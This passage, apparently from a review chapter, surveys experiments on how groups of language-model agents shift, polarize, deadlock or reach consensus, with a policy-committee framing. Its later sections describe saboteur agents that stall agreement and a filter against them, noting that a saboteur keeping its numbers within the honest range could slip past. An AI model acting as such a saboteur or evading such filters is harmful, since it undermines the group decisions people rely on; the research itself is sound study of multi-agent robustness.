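The biases described so far favoured a particular word or kind of investment. Agents can also show agreement drift, in which their ratings move toward the "agree" end of a scale, whatever statement they are rating.

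Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, found such a drift in populations of 140 agents, all copies of either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B. The agents discussed the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced. Their initial opinions were spread evenly from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each encounter, one agent argued for its view and the other could accept it and move a step closer, reject it and move a step away, or ignore it.

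Both kinds of population came to agree with the statement that the ship stays the same and, in separate runs, with the statement that it becomes a different ship. No opinion about the puzzle can explain both results. In the line for choice shifts, this tendency to agree is a nonzero a that points to the "agree" end even when the experimenter reverses the meaning of the scale.

Asymmetric persuasion seems to explain why Mistral agents ended up agreeing with the statement. The more a peer agreed with it, the more likely a Mistral agent was to accept that peer's view, and it rarely accepted a disagreeing one. If persuasion works mainly in one direction, repeated conversations will move the population that way. Llama agents accepted nearly any view at a high rate. That alone would pull them toward the middle of the scale, so it does not explain why they also ended up agreeing with the statement.

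In the settlement case, the wording of the motion could then determine the vote. If agents drift toward agreement, one group might adopt "We should accept the offer" while another group, given the opposite motion, adopts "We should reject the offer." A designer can check for this by running the case with each wording. If the group adopts both motions, its vote contains no information about the offer.

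Agreement drift also depends on who talks to whom. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) placed 100 agents in networks and varied homophily, the agents' tendency to link with others on their own side. Half the agents started at "strongly agree" and half at "strongly disagree" with the statement that the ship is the same. Llama 3.2 3B agents moved toward agreement unless the two sides had no contact. Agents using Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, hardly moved.

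Among Llama agents, the agreeing side could win even when it started with only 10% of the agents, provided that every link joined agents from opposite sides. In such a network, every disagreeing agent starts with only agreeing neighbours, however few agreeing agents there are overall. A local majority can therefore explain the result without any preference for agreement.

The explanation fails for another version of the experiment, in which each agent also learned how its neighbours' opinions were distributed. The 10% minority of Llama agents then prevailed at every level of homophily except complete separation, even when most of an agent's neighbours were on its own side. Gemma agents also began to move toward agreement when there was enough contact between the sides. This network experiment used only one wording of the statement, so the Llama agents might have preferred that answer. The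 earlier results with both wordings make agreement drift the more likely explanation, although they came from a different version of Llama. All of these models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters.

### How more capable models differ

In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) tested six larger models with a design that guards against agreement drift. Ten agents with short personas discussed government subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. After each round, they rated six statements, three in favour of subsidies and three against. An agent that agreed equally with all six would score 0 on a scale from −1 to 1.

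The standard deviation of the agents' scores was 0.47 at the start. The researchers also ran agents that answered the survey equally often but had no discussion. The table gives the final standard deviation with and without discussion for the four models that have both figures. The values without discussion for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 are approximate because they come from the reported differences.

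| Model | Without discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

Claude Opus 5 agents became just as uniform without hearing from one another as they did in discussion, so the last column alone is not evidence that the model conforms strongly. GPT-4.1 agents working alone ended up further apart than they started, and discussion brought them closer together. For Claude Sonnet 5, discussion preserved some disagreement that would otherwise have disappeared.

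Peers had a clearer effect on Opus 5 when the researchers gave agents firmly committed personas on opposite sides. Without discussion, every agent from the five models tested this way stayed on its side for all 20 rounds. With discussion, 40% of the Opus 5 agents finished on the other side. GPT-5.6 Sol agents moved about twice as far from their starting positions as they had without discussion, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents stayed in two separate camps. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues call this loss of an assigned stance "alignment drift". Unlike agreement drift, it has no fixed direction.

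The comparison does not isolate the effect of discussion, because the agents without discussion also wrote no statements, and Jang's sealed monologues showed that writing alone can change agents' final positions. Each condition also had only three to five runs. Still, the differences between models are large, and their order was similar on a second issue, the four-day working week. Newer models were not consistently more independent than GPT-4.1. A model's behaviour here also does not predict how related models behave elsewhere. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 moved the least of the six models in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's word test.

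### What binary choices and naming games leave out

When agents must choose between two options, ordinary convergence can look like amplification. Suppose five agents rate the settlement case at 3, 3, 5, 5 and 5, where 4 is the midpoint and higher numbers favour escalation. If they all then move to their average of 4.2, the mean has not changed and every agent is closer to the midpoint. But an experimenter who recorded only which side of the midpoint each agent was on would see a 3–2 split become a unanimous vote to escalate. The group would take the same action as it would under a real biased consensus, but a designer could prevent this by letting the agents report how strongly they hold their views.

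Okawa's equation also gives no weight to an agent's own earlier choice. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues compared several classical models of opinion change and found that Friedkin and Johnsen's best described the discussions of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In that model, agents average their peers' views with their own opening view. Because averaging keeps a group within its opening range, these groups should be less prone to runaway growth than the table for J = 1.5 suggests. Claude Sonnet 5's discussions fit a different model, which pulls opinions toward the ends of the scale.

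Agents in the simple tests give no reasons for their choices. In the spin model, an agent's own preference h stays fixed and only its peers' choices change. A message that reveals a new fact should change h. This change could break a biased consensus, as happened when some of Li's agents shared their private facts and abandoned an option that nearly all had favoured. It could also strengthen the consensus if most of the arguments support the shared leaning. Flint and colleagues ran a version of the naming game in which agents gave short justifications. Biases still arose from neutral preferences and grew with the population, but they have not established whether reversals also occur in this version.

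The naming game also rewards agents for matching, and the words have no consequences outside the game. Agents that advise on a settlement may have no reason to match, unless they are instructed to reach consensus. Their choice affects someone else, and the merits of the case should give them a much stronger preference than 52.5%. With h = 0.5, an agent alone would choose the better option 73% of the time, and the group could lock into the worse one only if J were well above 1.5.

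Real disputes also have more than two options. Okawa extends the equation to any number of options, but the extended version treats them all as equally different from one another. A partial settlement, however, lies between full acceptance and escalation, and agents from both sides might accept it as a compromise even if none of them preferred it at the start.

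## Whether discussion makes the group more cautious or more extreme

Discussion does not reliably move language-model agents further in the direction they already lean. In an experiment modelled on the classic human studies of group polarization, the groups' average view barely changed. In other experiments, agents moved against their initial lean or toward their partners' views. An experiment can distinguish polarization from a general drift in one direction only if some groups start out leaning one way and some the other, and only one of the three main experiments included both. The papers on these three experiments do not describe a matched control in which agents worked alone.

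### A direct test of polarization

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* adapts Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment, in which French students liked de Gaulle more after discussing him. Four agents start with assigned ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, so every group starts with a mean of +1.5. They discuss one question until they agree, and then each gives a new rating. The 24 configurations use three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 26B) and several prompt wordings.

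The mean shift was −0.09, with a rough 90% interval from −0.28 to +0.10, so strong polarization in this set-up is unlikely. The group's final mean lay between 1 and 2 in 21 of the 24 runs. Individual ratings also converged on this middle range, which contained half of the opening ratings and 69% of the final ones.

Because every group had the same opening mean, the result cannot separate a from b. The shift equation gives

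−0.09 = a + 1.5b

which fits a group with almost no tendency of any kind (a = 0, b = −0.06). It also fits a group that polarizes (b = 0.3) while drifting toward the negative end of the scale (a = −0.54). A second set of groups opening at 0, −1, −2 and −3 would tell these apart.

In twelve earlier trial runs, the consensus moved further, ending 0.58 points closer to the centre than the opening mean. The opening spread in these runs, the widest of three, does not explain the larger movement, because the main runs used the same four ratings. Prompt wording may explain some of the difference, since one wording of the agents' profiles produced a shift of −0.44 on its own in the main runs.

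The researchers then tried to produce polarization by adding a one-sentence rule to every agent's profile. Four of the rules came from explanations of polarization in people, and a fifth, conformity pressure, should reduce it. The table compares groups given each rule with matched groups given none.

| Rule | What the sentence tells the agent | Predicted effect on the shift | Measured effect | Speaking turns per run |
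|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 2.5 |
| Persuasive arguments | It agrees more easily with arguments it has not heard before | Higher | +0.19 | 2.3 |
| Value expression | It prefers saying what it thinks to settling in the middle | Higher | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| Fact framing | The question is one of fact, not opinion | Higher | −0.03 | 2.8 |
| Involvement | It cares about the question | Higher | −0.08 | 3.8 |
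| Conformity pressure | It would rather not hold the group up | Lower | −0.23 | 2.3 |

Only conformity pressure had an effect whose 90% interval excluded zero. The four polarizing rules failed this test by different margins. The published figures imply an interval of about −0.02 to +0.40 for persuasive arguments, which only just includes zero. For conformity pressure, the reduction lies between about 0.03 and 0.43. The evidence for the two effects is therefore nearly equal in strength, although only conformity pressure counts as established. Five independent tests at this threshold would also have a 23% chance of producing at least one success even if no rule had any effect.

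Value expression is the clearest failure to make the groups more extreme, because the agents followed the instruction. They spoke two and a half times as much as the baseline groups, but their ratings ended near the same middle position.

The experiment is a weak test of the argument explanation for two reasons. First, the agents said little. With 2.5 speaking turns among four agents, at least one usually said nothing before the group agreed. Second, the researchers assigned the opening ratings. In Burnstein and Vinokur's theory, the lean comes from the arguments that members know, but giving an agent a rating of +3 does not give it more arguments for +3. The lean may therefore be unrelated to the supply of arguments, in which case the theory does not predict polarization. Letting agents form their own ratings would restore the link between the lean and the arguments.

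The most extreme agent, at +3, was also already at the top of the scale and could only stay there or move down. The group's mean could therefore rise only if the other three agents together moved up by more than that agent moved down.

### The utilitarian shift

Groups of models shift toward utilitarian answers when they judge certain moral dilemmas. A utilitarian judges an act by the total good it does, even if the act breaks a moral rule such as the rule against killing. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked models whether it is acceptable to harm one person to help several. Human groups also tend to give more utilitarian answers than individuals, as one of the researchers reported in 2022.

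The experiment used six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3 32B and QwQ. In the solo condition, an agent read a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds to try to reach a consensus. Each copy rated the act in every round, then wrote a private reflection after the discussion and rated the act once more.

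Across all dilemmas and models, groups rated the acts as more acceptable than lone agents did, with an estimated effect of 0.31 on the logit scale. This means that the odds of exceeding any given rating were 36% higher for groups (e^0.31 ≈ 1.36). The effect came from personal dilemmas, in which someone does the harm directly, for example by pushing a person to their death to save five others. In these dilemmas the effect was 0.594, which raises the odds by 81%. If lone agents rated an act above 3 in 30% of cases, groups would do so in about 44%. Keshmirian and colleagues found no significant change in impersonal dilemmas, in which someone does the harm indirectly, for example by flipping a switch.

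In personal dilemmas, pairs shifted by 0.712 and groups of three by 0.572, a difference that was not significant. Estimated shifts varied more between models, from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, which shifted significantly only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma.

#### Polarization, convergence or drift

The direction of the shift counts against polarization. On personal dilemmas, agents working alone gave mean ratings from 2.66 (GPT-4.1) to 3.56 (QwQ), so every model leaned toward "unacceptable". Polarization alone would have lowered these ratings further, but discussing in groups raised them.

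Ratings that rise from below the midpoint of 4 could be converging on the centre or drifting toward acceptance. Convergence might also explain why ratings of impersonal dilemmas didn't change, if lone agents already rated those closer to 4. But if all six models converged at the same rate, the ones that started furthest below 4 should have moved most. GPT-4.1 started lowest and moved least, while Gemma started second highest and moved most.

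In the one discussion that Keshmirian and colleagues print in full, the agents' ratings also move well past the centre of the scale. The agents discussed a wartime dilemma in which an enemy doctor demands that a parent choose one of two children for a fatal experiment. If the parent refuses, the doctor will take both. The agents rated how acceptable it would be to choose.

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Private rating |
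|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Second | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Averaging or copying can't produce this sequence. The first agent moved to 4 when the highest rating so far was 3, and the second agent responded with a 5. Later the first agent privately gave a 7, which nobody had proposed. Social comparison could carry members past their peers, but only in the direction the group already leans, and these agents started on the "unacceptable" side and moved the other way.

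Drift therefore fits best, although a single published example may not be typical. The discussion suggests one way the drift could build up. The agents mention early on that the parent acts under duress and wants to limit the harm, and they keep returning to both points. In each turn, the agent praises the previous turn, treats its rating as a reason to reconsider, and sometimes concludes that even the new rating is too low. When the second agent moves from 5 to 6, it adds only a remark about the personal growth that can follow trauma.

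#### What a solo control could change

An agent might shift in the same way just by writing more text on its own. Keshmirian and colleagues compared a lone agent that wrote one argument with group members that wrote seven texts each, counting the private reflection. The discussion prompt also invited agents to adjust their opinion if the arguments justified it, while the solo prompt did not mention changing one's mind. The measured shift could therefore come from any or all of the peers, the extra writing and the invitation to reconsider.

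Hao's test of reconsideration prompts and Jang's sealed monologues showed that the last two can matter a great deal. A sealed monologue would be simple to add here, with one agent writing six contributions and a reflection about the dilemma while reading only its own earlier texts. If its rating also climbed from 2 to 6, the utilitarian shift would come from prolonged reasoning rather than from being in a group.

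The cause of a shift toward caution or extremity matters to a designer, because replacing a committee with one agent that deliberates for longer would remove a shift caused by group interaction but not one caused by the reasoning itself.

#### Whether the mechanism is human

A higher rating can reflect more concern for outcomes, less concern for moral rules or a greater willingness to act. Marta Rokosz and colleagues separated these three explanations in a 2025 experiment on people. According to Keshmirian and colleagues, the result was greater sensitivity to consequences, with no change in the other two. Keshmirian's team gave the agents several more questionnaires to test whether the same holds for models.

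One of these varies whether acting leads to the best outcome and whether it respects a moral norm. When the researchers pooled the six models, groups became significantly more favourable only to acts that did both (0.33, p = 0.045). This resembles the human pattern and gives no sign of a greater willingness to break rules, since these acts break none. Individual models behaved differently. GPT-4.1 groups changed only on acts that broke a norm for a better outcome, and Llama groups changed the most. Keshmirian and colleagues therefore conclude that models reach a human-like result in a different way from humans.

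The second questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, measures impartial beneficence, which is equal concern for everyone, including strangers, and instrumental harm, which is the willingness to hurt some people to help others. The paper's text reports that groups agreed more with impartial beneficence, but its table shows lower agreement for five of the six models. The table also shows higher agreement with instrumental harm for five of the six. Discussion mostly made the agents less impartial and more willing to do harm if the table's signs are correct, but it did the opposite if they are reversed. The specific mechanism is therefore the least secure part of the study.

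In the table, the two parts of the scale move in opposite directions for every model, and both changes are significant for three models. On either reading, a simple drift toward the "agree" end, like the one Cau and colleagues found, does not explain this pattern, because it would have raised agreement with both parts.

Not all models became more utilitarian on every kind of dilemma, either. A separate set of dilemmas compared harmful acts with harmful omissions, such as hiding a partner's betrayal from a close friend to protect the relationship. Qwen2.5 groups became less accepting of harmful acts (−1.23) and more accepting of omissions (+0.85). GPT-4.1 and Gemma groups became less accepting of omissions (−1.92 and −1.05).

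The researchers also examined the language of the arguments for an explanation. One emotion classifier labelled 39% of solo arguments as disgust, compared with 19% of group arguments, while the share it labelled neutral rose from 37% to 51%. This would fit a theory from human research that groups become more utilitarian because discussion reduces stress and negative emotion. A second classifier found that the share of arguments expressing approval rose from 12% to 33%. But agents in the printed discussion begin nearly every turn by thanking the other agent, so the classifier may have detected approval of that agent rather than of the act. Other features associated with utilitarian judgments in people, such as more abstract wording, had almost no relation to the agents' ratings.

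### Risk in pairs

Moral dilemmas of this kind involve no risk in the sense of Stoner's experiments, because the reader knows what each choice will cause. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with uncertain outcomes. An agent looks for food at one of nine locations on a line, with a predator at the far end. Location L gives L² points, from 1 at the first location to 81 at the ninth. The chance of an attack also rises with L, and an attacked agent loses 10 points. Agents have to learn the chances from experience.

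All the agents were copies of Llama-3.3-70B. Each played 120 trials alone and then 60 with a partner. In the paired trials, both agents chose privately, and the pair went to the midpoint of their two choices, rounded up. They then saw each other's choices and the result. They exchanged no messages, so the experiment shows how agents respond to a partner's behaviour, not to arguments.

Okada and colleagues gave most agents a risky, neutral or averse persona and ran 100 pairs for each of four combinations of personas. They also ran 50 pairs without personas. They published the average choices agents made alone and in pairs, so the total shift can be split into the members' movement and the effect of the decision rule.

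| Pair | Mean choice alone | Mean choice when paired | Members' movement | Effect of the rule | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky and risky | 7.18 | 6.93 | −0.25 | +0.14 | −0.11 |
| Risky and neutral | 5.80 | 5.76 | −0.04 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| Risky and averse | 5.21 | 5.67 | +0.46 | +0.19 | +0.65 |
| Averse and neutral | 3.72 | 4.14 | +0.42 | +0.16 | +0.58 |
| No persona | 4.26 | 4.01 | −0.25 | +0.18 | −0.07 |

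Rounding up made every kind of pair bolder by 0.14 to 0.22 locations without changing anyone's choice. In the risky–neutral pairs, this effect was larger than the whole shift. A designer who rounds a committee's average rating to the nearest available action could introduce a similar bias without noticing.

The two combinations of like-minded agents give the best test of polarization because their members already lean the same way. Pairs of risky agents started 2.18 locations above the midpoint of 5, and pairs without personas started 0.74 below it. Polarization would have made the first bolder and the second more cautious, but both became more cautious by a quarter of a location. Fitting the shift equation to both results gives a = −0.25 and b = 0, a small drift toward caution. This result is only suggestive, because two points always fit a line exactly and the pairs also differed in whether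 they had personas.

In mixed pairs, the more cautious partner moved forward and the bolder one moved back, as in a sample of 764 people who had done the same task. Across all the pairs with personas, the cautious agents moved 0.67 locations toward their partner and the bold agents 0.36. Among people, the bold members moved more (0.54, against 0.34 for the cautious ones). As a result, pairing made agents with personas slightly bolder on average and people slightly more cautious.

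#### Compromise or learning

The cautious agents may have moved because they learned from the results, rather than to accommodate a partner. Under the "averse" persona, an agent is told that the best choice is the one with the highest average payoff and that it should weigh gains and losses evenly. It is not told to be cautious. The researchers dropped two other, more timid personas because they never left the first location. Averse agents earned 7.7 points per trial alone, while the members of risky–averse pairs earned 15.9. An agent that wants the highest average payoff has a good reason to move forward after seeing such results, even if its partner caused them.

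To isolate the partner's effect, a control would take a lone agent to the same joint locations and show it the same rewards and attacks, but leave out the partner. Any movement beyond that agent's would be due to the partner's choices. An ordinary solo control would not be enough, because a lone agent that stays near the start never learns what rewards the farther locations offer.

The trial-by-trial data suggest that the partner's choices mattered less to agents than to people. For each location that separated a person from their partner, the person moved back by about 0.37 on the next trial, compared with about 0.08 for an agent. People also adjusted when the partner had just moved toward them, but agents showed no detectable adjustment. Okada and colleagues fitted several models of choice to each agent's behaviour. The estimated concern for the partner's preference was zero or less for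 42% of agents, compared with 22% of people.

The experiment does not test the old idea that groups take more risk because members feel less responsible, since agents shared responsibility in every paired trial. After each of these trials, agents divided the credit for a reward or the blame for an attack, and they chose an equal split 74% of the time. Like people, they claimed slightly more credit than blame, but the bias was less than half as large as in people. After the researchers accounted for the distance between partners, this bias was not significantly related to how much weight an agent gave its partner. An agent's statements about responsibility are therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a group.

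### When agents move apart

A large simulated network of agents can also bipolarize, or split into opposed camps. That would be weak evidence about whether a committee of five becomes more hawkish, because agents in a large network can end up talking mainly to those who agree with them, while every member of a small committee usually reads every message.

In committees of that kind, discussion mostly reduces differences, as it did among the GPT-4.1 agents studied by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, where even some agents with firmly committed personas switched sides. A designer could still recreate the conditions for a split by dividing agents into teams that rarely exchange messages.

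Competition can widen differences in risk-taking between agents without any discussion. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play poker, first at tables of six copies of the same model and then at tables with one of each. Against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 was the boldest, voluntarily entering about 45% of hands, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most cautious. At the mixed tables, GPT-5.4 entered and raised more often, and Gemini did both less often. The other four models did not change significantly.

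Rong and colleagues compare this to social polarization, but it is not group polarization in the sense used here, because poker players are opponents who make no joint decision, and the group as a whole did not move toward either extreme. The changes could simply be good play. Betting pays more against opponents who fold easily, and folding makes more sense against opponents who raise often. GPT-5.4's bolder play won it 31% of hands at the mixed tables, up from 17% against its own copies.

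The result is still relevant to a dispute between two AI systems that are each a committee of agents. Members of one committee may move closer together while the two committees move further apart. An experiment on a single committee would not detect this.

### Risk, morality and the choice to escalate

The table sorts the main results by the pattern they fit best and by what the agents had to judge.

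| Experiment | Judgment | Opening leans tested | Pattern that fits best | Uncertain outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted de Gaulle experiment | Opinion | One side only | Little movement of the mean | No |
| Utilitarian shift, personal dilemmas | Moral acceptability | One side only | Drift toward acceptance | No |
| Pairs of like-minded agents (Okada and colleagues) | Risky choice | Both sides | Small drift toward caution | Yes |
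| Pairs of unlike agents (Okada and colleagues) | Risky choice | Both sides | Convergence, slightly bolder overall | Yes |
| Policy debates (Jang and colleagues) | Opinion | Both sides | Convergence on a common endpoint | No |
| Ship of Theseus (Cau and colleagues) | Agreement with a statement | Even spread | Drift toward agreement | No |

Only Okada's experiment is directly relevant to risk-taking in a joint decision, but its agents could not give each other reasons. The poker games involve risk but no joint decision. The moral dilemmas show how groups judge harm, not how much uncertainty they will accept.

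The utilitarian shift favours whichever option is expected to produce the greater total good, so whether it moves a group toward escalation depends on how the case describes the consequences. If a strike would certainly kill ten people and save a hundred, a more utilitarian group would be more willing to order it. The same group would also be more willing to accept a settlement that would abandon one village to an occupier and spare a city.

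The kind of harm may matter too. The shift appeared in dilemmas where the agent would cause the harm directly, but not in those where the harm would come through a mechanism. A system that recommends escalation usually causes harm indirectly, through orders that other people or machines carry out. In that respect, its decisions are closer to the impersonal dilemmas, where discussion had no detectable effect.

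It is just as hard to say which of the two options is riskier. Escalation is riskier when the settlement is certain and the fight could go either way. But if the other side might break the agreement after the first concession, settling is also risky, and a group that has become more cautious might reject it. Experimenters should therefore ask the agents to rate the risk of each option before they discuss the case. Otherwise, they could mistake a move toward escalation for boldness when the agents were trying to avoid a risk.

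Stoner's choice dilemmas would be a cleaner test than any of the tasks in the table, because they state the odds and allow discussion. An experimenter would need some stories that lean toward risk, like the one about the engineer's new job, and some that lean toward caution, like the one about the doubtful marriage. The stories would have to be new, since models may have read the originals and their results. Each agent would first answer on its own. Some agents would then discuss the story in groups, while others wrote the same number of turns alone. If the groups accepted worse odds than the lone agents on the bold stories and demanded better odds on the cautious ones, that would be group polarization. If they accepted worse odds on both, that would be a drift toward risk.

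## Why groups fail to agree, or agree too soon

Discussion can make a group's decision more cautious or more extreme only if the group reaches a decision at all, and some decisions rest on agreement that means little. Three failures need separate treatment:

- In a deadlock, the discussion reaches its limit without the agreement that the decision rule requires.
- In an unstable agreement, enough members agree for the group to stop, but some would change their answers if they reconsidered.
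- In a premature consensus, the members agree before anyone has examined why they disagreed.

Telling agents to reach agreement may prevent a deadlock, but it may also make them agree too soon. In a discussion of a settlement offer, for example, the one agent with a good objection may drop it.

### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests agreement in the simplest case, where no agent has anything to gain from a particular answer. Each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 started with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had to agree on one of these starting numbers. In each round, every agent sent the others a number with a short justification and then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded only if all its agents then held the same number and it was one of the starting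 numbers.

Only 41.6% of 600 games succeeded. The success rate was 46.6% for groups of 4 and 33.3% for groups of 16. It also depended heavily on the model. Groups using Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of games, compared with 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Most failures were deadlocks, in which the group ran out of rounds.

The agents had instructions to look at which number most of the others were proposing, which helps little when everyone starts with a different number. A convention such as "take the lowest" would have produced agreement in one round, but only if every agent had used it. The members of these groups had nothing to disagree about, but they lacked a shared rule for choosing.

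Suspicion made agreement harder even when no saboteur was present. Qwen3-14B groups succeeded in 59.1% of games when their prompt included a warning that some agents might be trying to prevent agreement, and in 75.4% when it included an assurance that everyone was cooperative.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four real saboteurs to groups of eight honest agents. Even one saboteur sharply reduced the success rate. The saboteurs rarely got the group to accept a corrupted number and mostly prevented agreement until time ran out. If a settlement offer lapses when a group makes no decision, an agent trying to block the offer may not need to persuade anyone.

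### Filtering out extreme proposals

Computer scientists have studied agreement among unreliable machines since about 1980. If all members of a group can communicate with one another, there is a procedure that guarantees agreement among N members, including B saboteurs, as long as N is at least 3B + 1. The guarantee applies only to members that follow the procedure, and a prompted language model may not follow it. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether one part of such a procedure would help agents agree.

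That part is a filter that removes the B lowest and B highest numbers before an agent sees the rest. Suppose five agents propose 20, 22, 25, 30 and 50, and at most one of them is a saboteur, so B is 1. The filter removes 20 and 50, leaving 22, 25 and 30. If the saboteur sent the 50, its number is gone. If it had sent 24 instead, the filter would have removed 20 and 30 and kept the 24, which lies between two honest numbers. Whatever the saboteur sends, it cannot pull the others outside the range of the honest proposals.

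The experiment used 15 honest agents, all copies of Llama-3.2-3B, and saboteurs told to push the numbers up or down. Agreement on any number counted as success, even if no agent had started with it. The table gives the success rates at three sampling temperatures.

| Temperature | Two saboteurs, no filter | Two saboteurs, filter | Four saboteurs, no filter | Four saboteurs, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
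| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The percentages are rough because each comes from only ten runs, but the filter raised the success rate in all six comparisons. Even with no saboteurs, removing the six highest and six lowest numbers raised the success rate from 60% to 100%, so some of the benefit may come from showing each agent fewer numbers, all close together.

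The saboteurs were easy to filter out because they sent extreme numbers and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that a saboteur whose numbers stayed within the honest range could get past it. The filter also helped little in a network where agents saw only some of the others, because those groups usually agreed without it.

A policy committee would face another problem, because the filter discards extreme ratings whether they reflect sabotage or information. Suppose four agents rate the settlement case at 2, 2, 3 and 3, while a fifth rates it 7 because it alone has read a report of an imminent attack. The filter would discard the 7. Discarding an extreme value does no harm in the number game, since no number is better than another.

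### Deadlock over shared resources

Agents can also block one another through their actions. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with Edsger Dijkstra's 1965 dining philosophers problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, each holds only one and none can eat.

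The table shows how often groups of five copies of a model deadlocked, in 20 to 30 episodes per condition.

| Model | Acting simultaneously | Acting in turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random actions | 13% | 0% |

Random actions caused fewer deadlocks than any of the models, though the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Copies of one model tend to do the same thing at the same time, which causes this deadlock.

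Acting in turn eliminated deadlock for three of the five models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 still failed because their agents waited too often and ran out of time. In deadlocked episodes, Opus agents spent about 36% of their actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini agents.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested other remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash agents acting simultaneously. In one test, they told even-numbered agents to pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left, which cut deadlock from 90% to zero. Three rounds of messages before each action also cut it to zero, but a single round left it at 87%. With only one round, agents that had announced clashing plans could not revise them.

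A deadlock over resources is only analogous to a deadlock over policy. The dining philosophers have no disagreement, since all of them can eat and almost any order will do, so a fixed order solves their problem without settling a dispute. In a policy committee, a rule such as "the others defer to the security analyst" would end the deadlock by deciding who wins. An agent that favours escalation can also change its vote at any time, whereas a philosopher cannot pick up a fork that a neighbour holds. In both cases, though, agents may react to one another in the same way at the same moment, which also happens in moral debates.

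### Disputes over blame

In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts that had divided the forum's readers. The models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash (all since superseded), could blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. In the simultaneous format, both models gave a verdict, read each other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds.

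GPT and Claude failed to agree on 9.4% of the dilemmas, and GPT and Gemini on 17.4%. These figures understate how often disagreements went unresolved, because they include the many dilemmas on which the models agreed from the start. When their first verdicts differed, GPT and Claude failed to agree in about 28% of cases, and GPT and Gemini in 37.5%.

Two models can fail to agree even when one of them readily changes its verdict. Against Gemini, GPT changed its verdict on only 6 of the 1,000 dilemmas, while Gemini changed its verdict on 412, about 89% of those on which the two had disagreed. More than a third of these disagreements remained unresolved, so Gemini must often have switched to a verdict that still differed from GPT's.

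A second prompt told the models to give consensus more weight. GPT then changed its verdict 18 times as often when paired with Gemini, but the pair's rate of agreement rose only from 82.6% to 92.7%. In some pairs, both models switched at the same time, each adopting the verdict the other had just abandoned, so they still disagreed.

### Competing incentives

A dispute over interests differs from one over blame because each side may prefer a poor agreement to none. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, tested this with a game in which 36 agents had to agree on red or blue. Half of them earned £0.20 for red and £0.15 for blue, and the other half earned the reverse. Nobody earned anything unless all 36 chose the same colour within 50 rounds. Giving way would therefore cost an agent £0.05, while deadlock would cost it at least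 £0.15. Each agent could see only its network neighbours' colours.

Under the six conditions that all the models faced, ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 129 of 180 games (about 72%), while six open-weight models agreed in 2 of 1,080. The open-weight models also played under other conditions, and agreed in 165 of 2,160 games overall (7.6%). People in similar experiments agreed in 18% to 95% of games, depending on the set-up.

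The table shows how often ChatGPT groups agreed, out of 30 games per condition.

| Network | No messages | Messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A few highly connected agents | 28 | 30 |
| Small world (local clusters with shortcuts between them) | 23 | 30 |
| Nine cliques of four agents, loosely linked | 0 | 18 |

ChatGPT agents mostly followed the majority of their neighbours. In the cliques, this rule could cause a deadlock, because an agent whose neighbours are all red sees agreement even if most of the network is blue. Messages helped because the agents used them to report what was happening elsewhere in the network. A composite AI system divided into teams could get stuck in the same way.

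Some open models did better when agents could message the whole network. Mistral Large agents then agreed in 28 of 30 games and Qwen 2.5 3B agents in all 30, but agents using Llama 3 70B or the two larger Qwen models never agreed, so larger models were not always more flexible.

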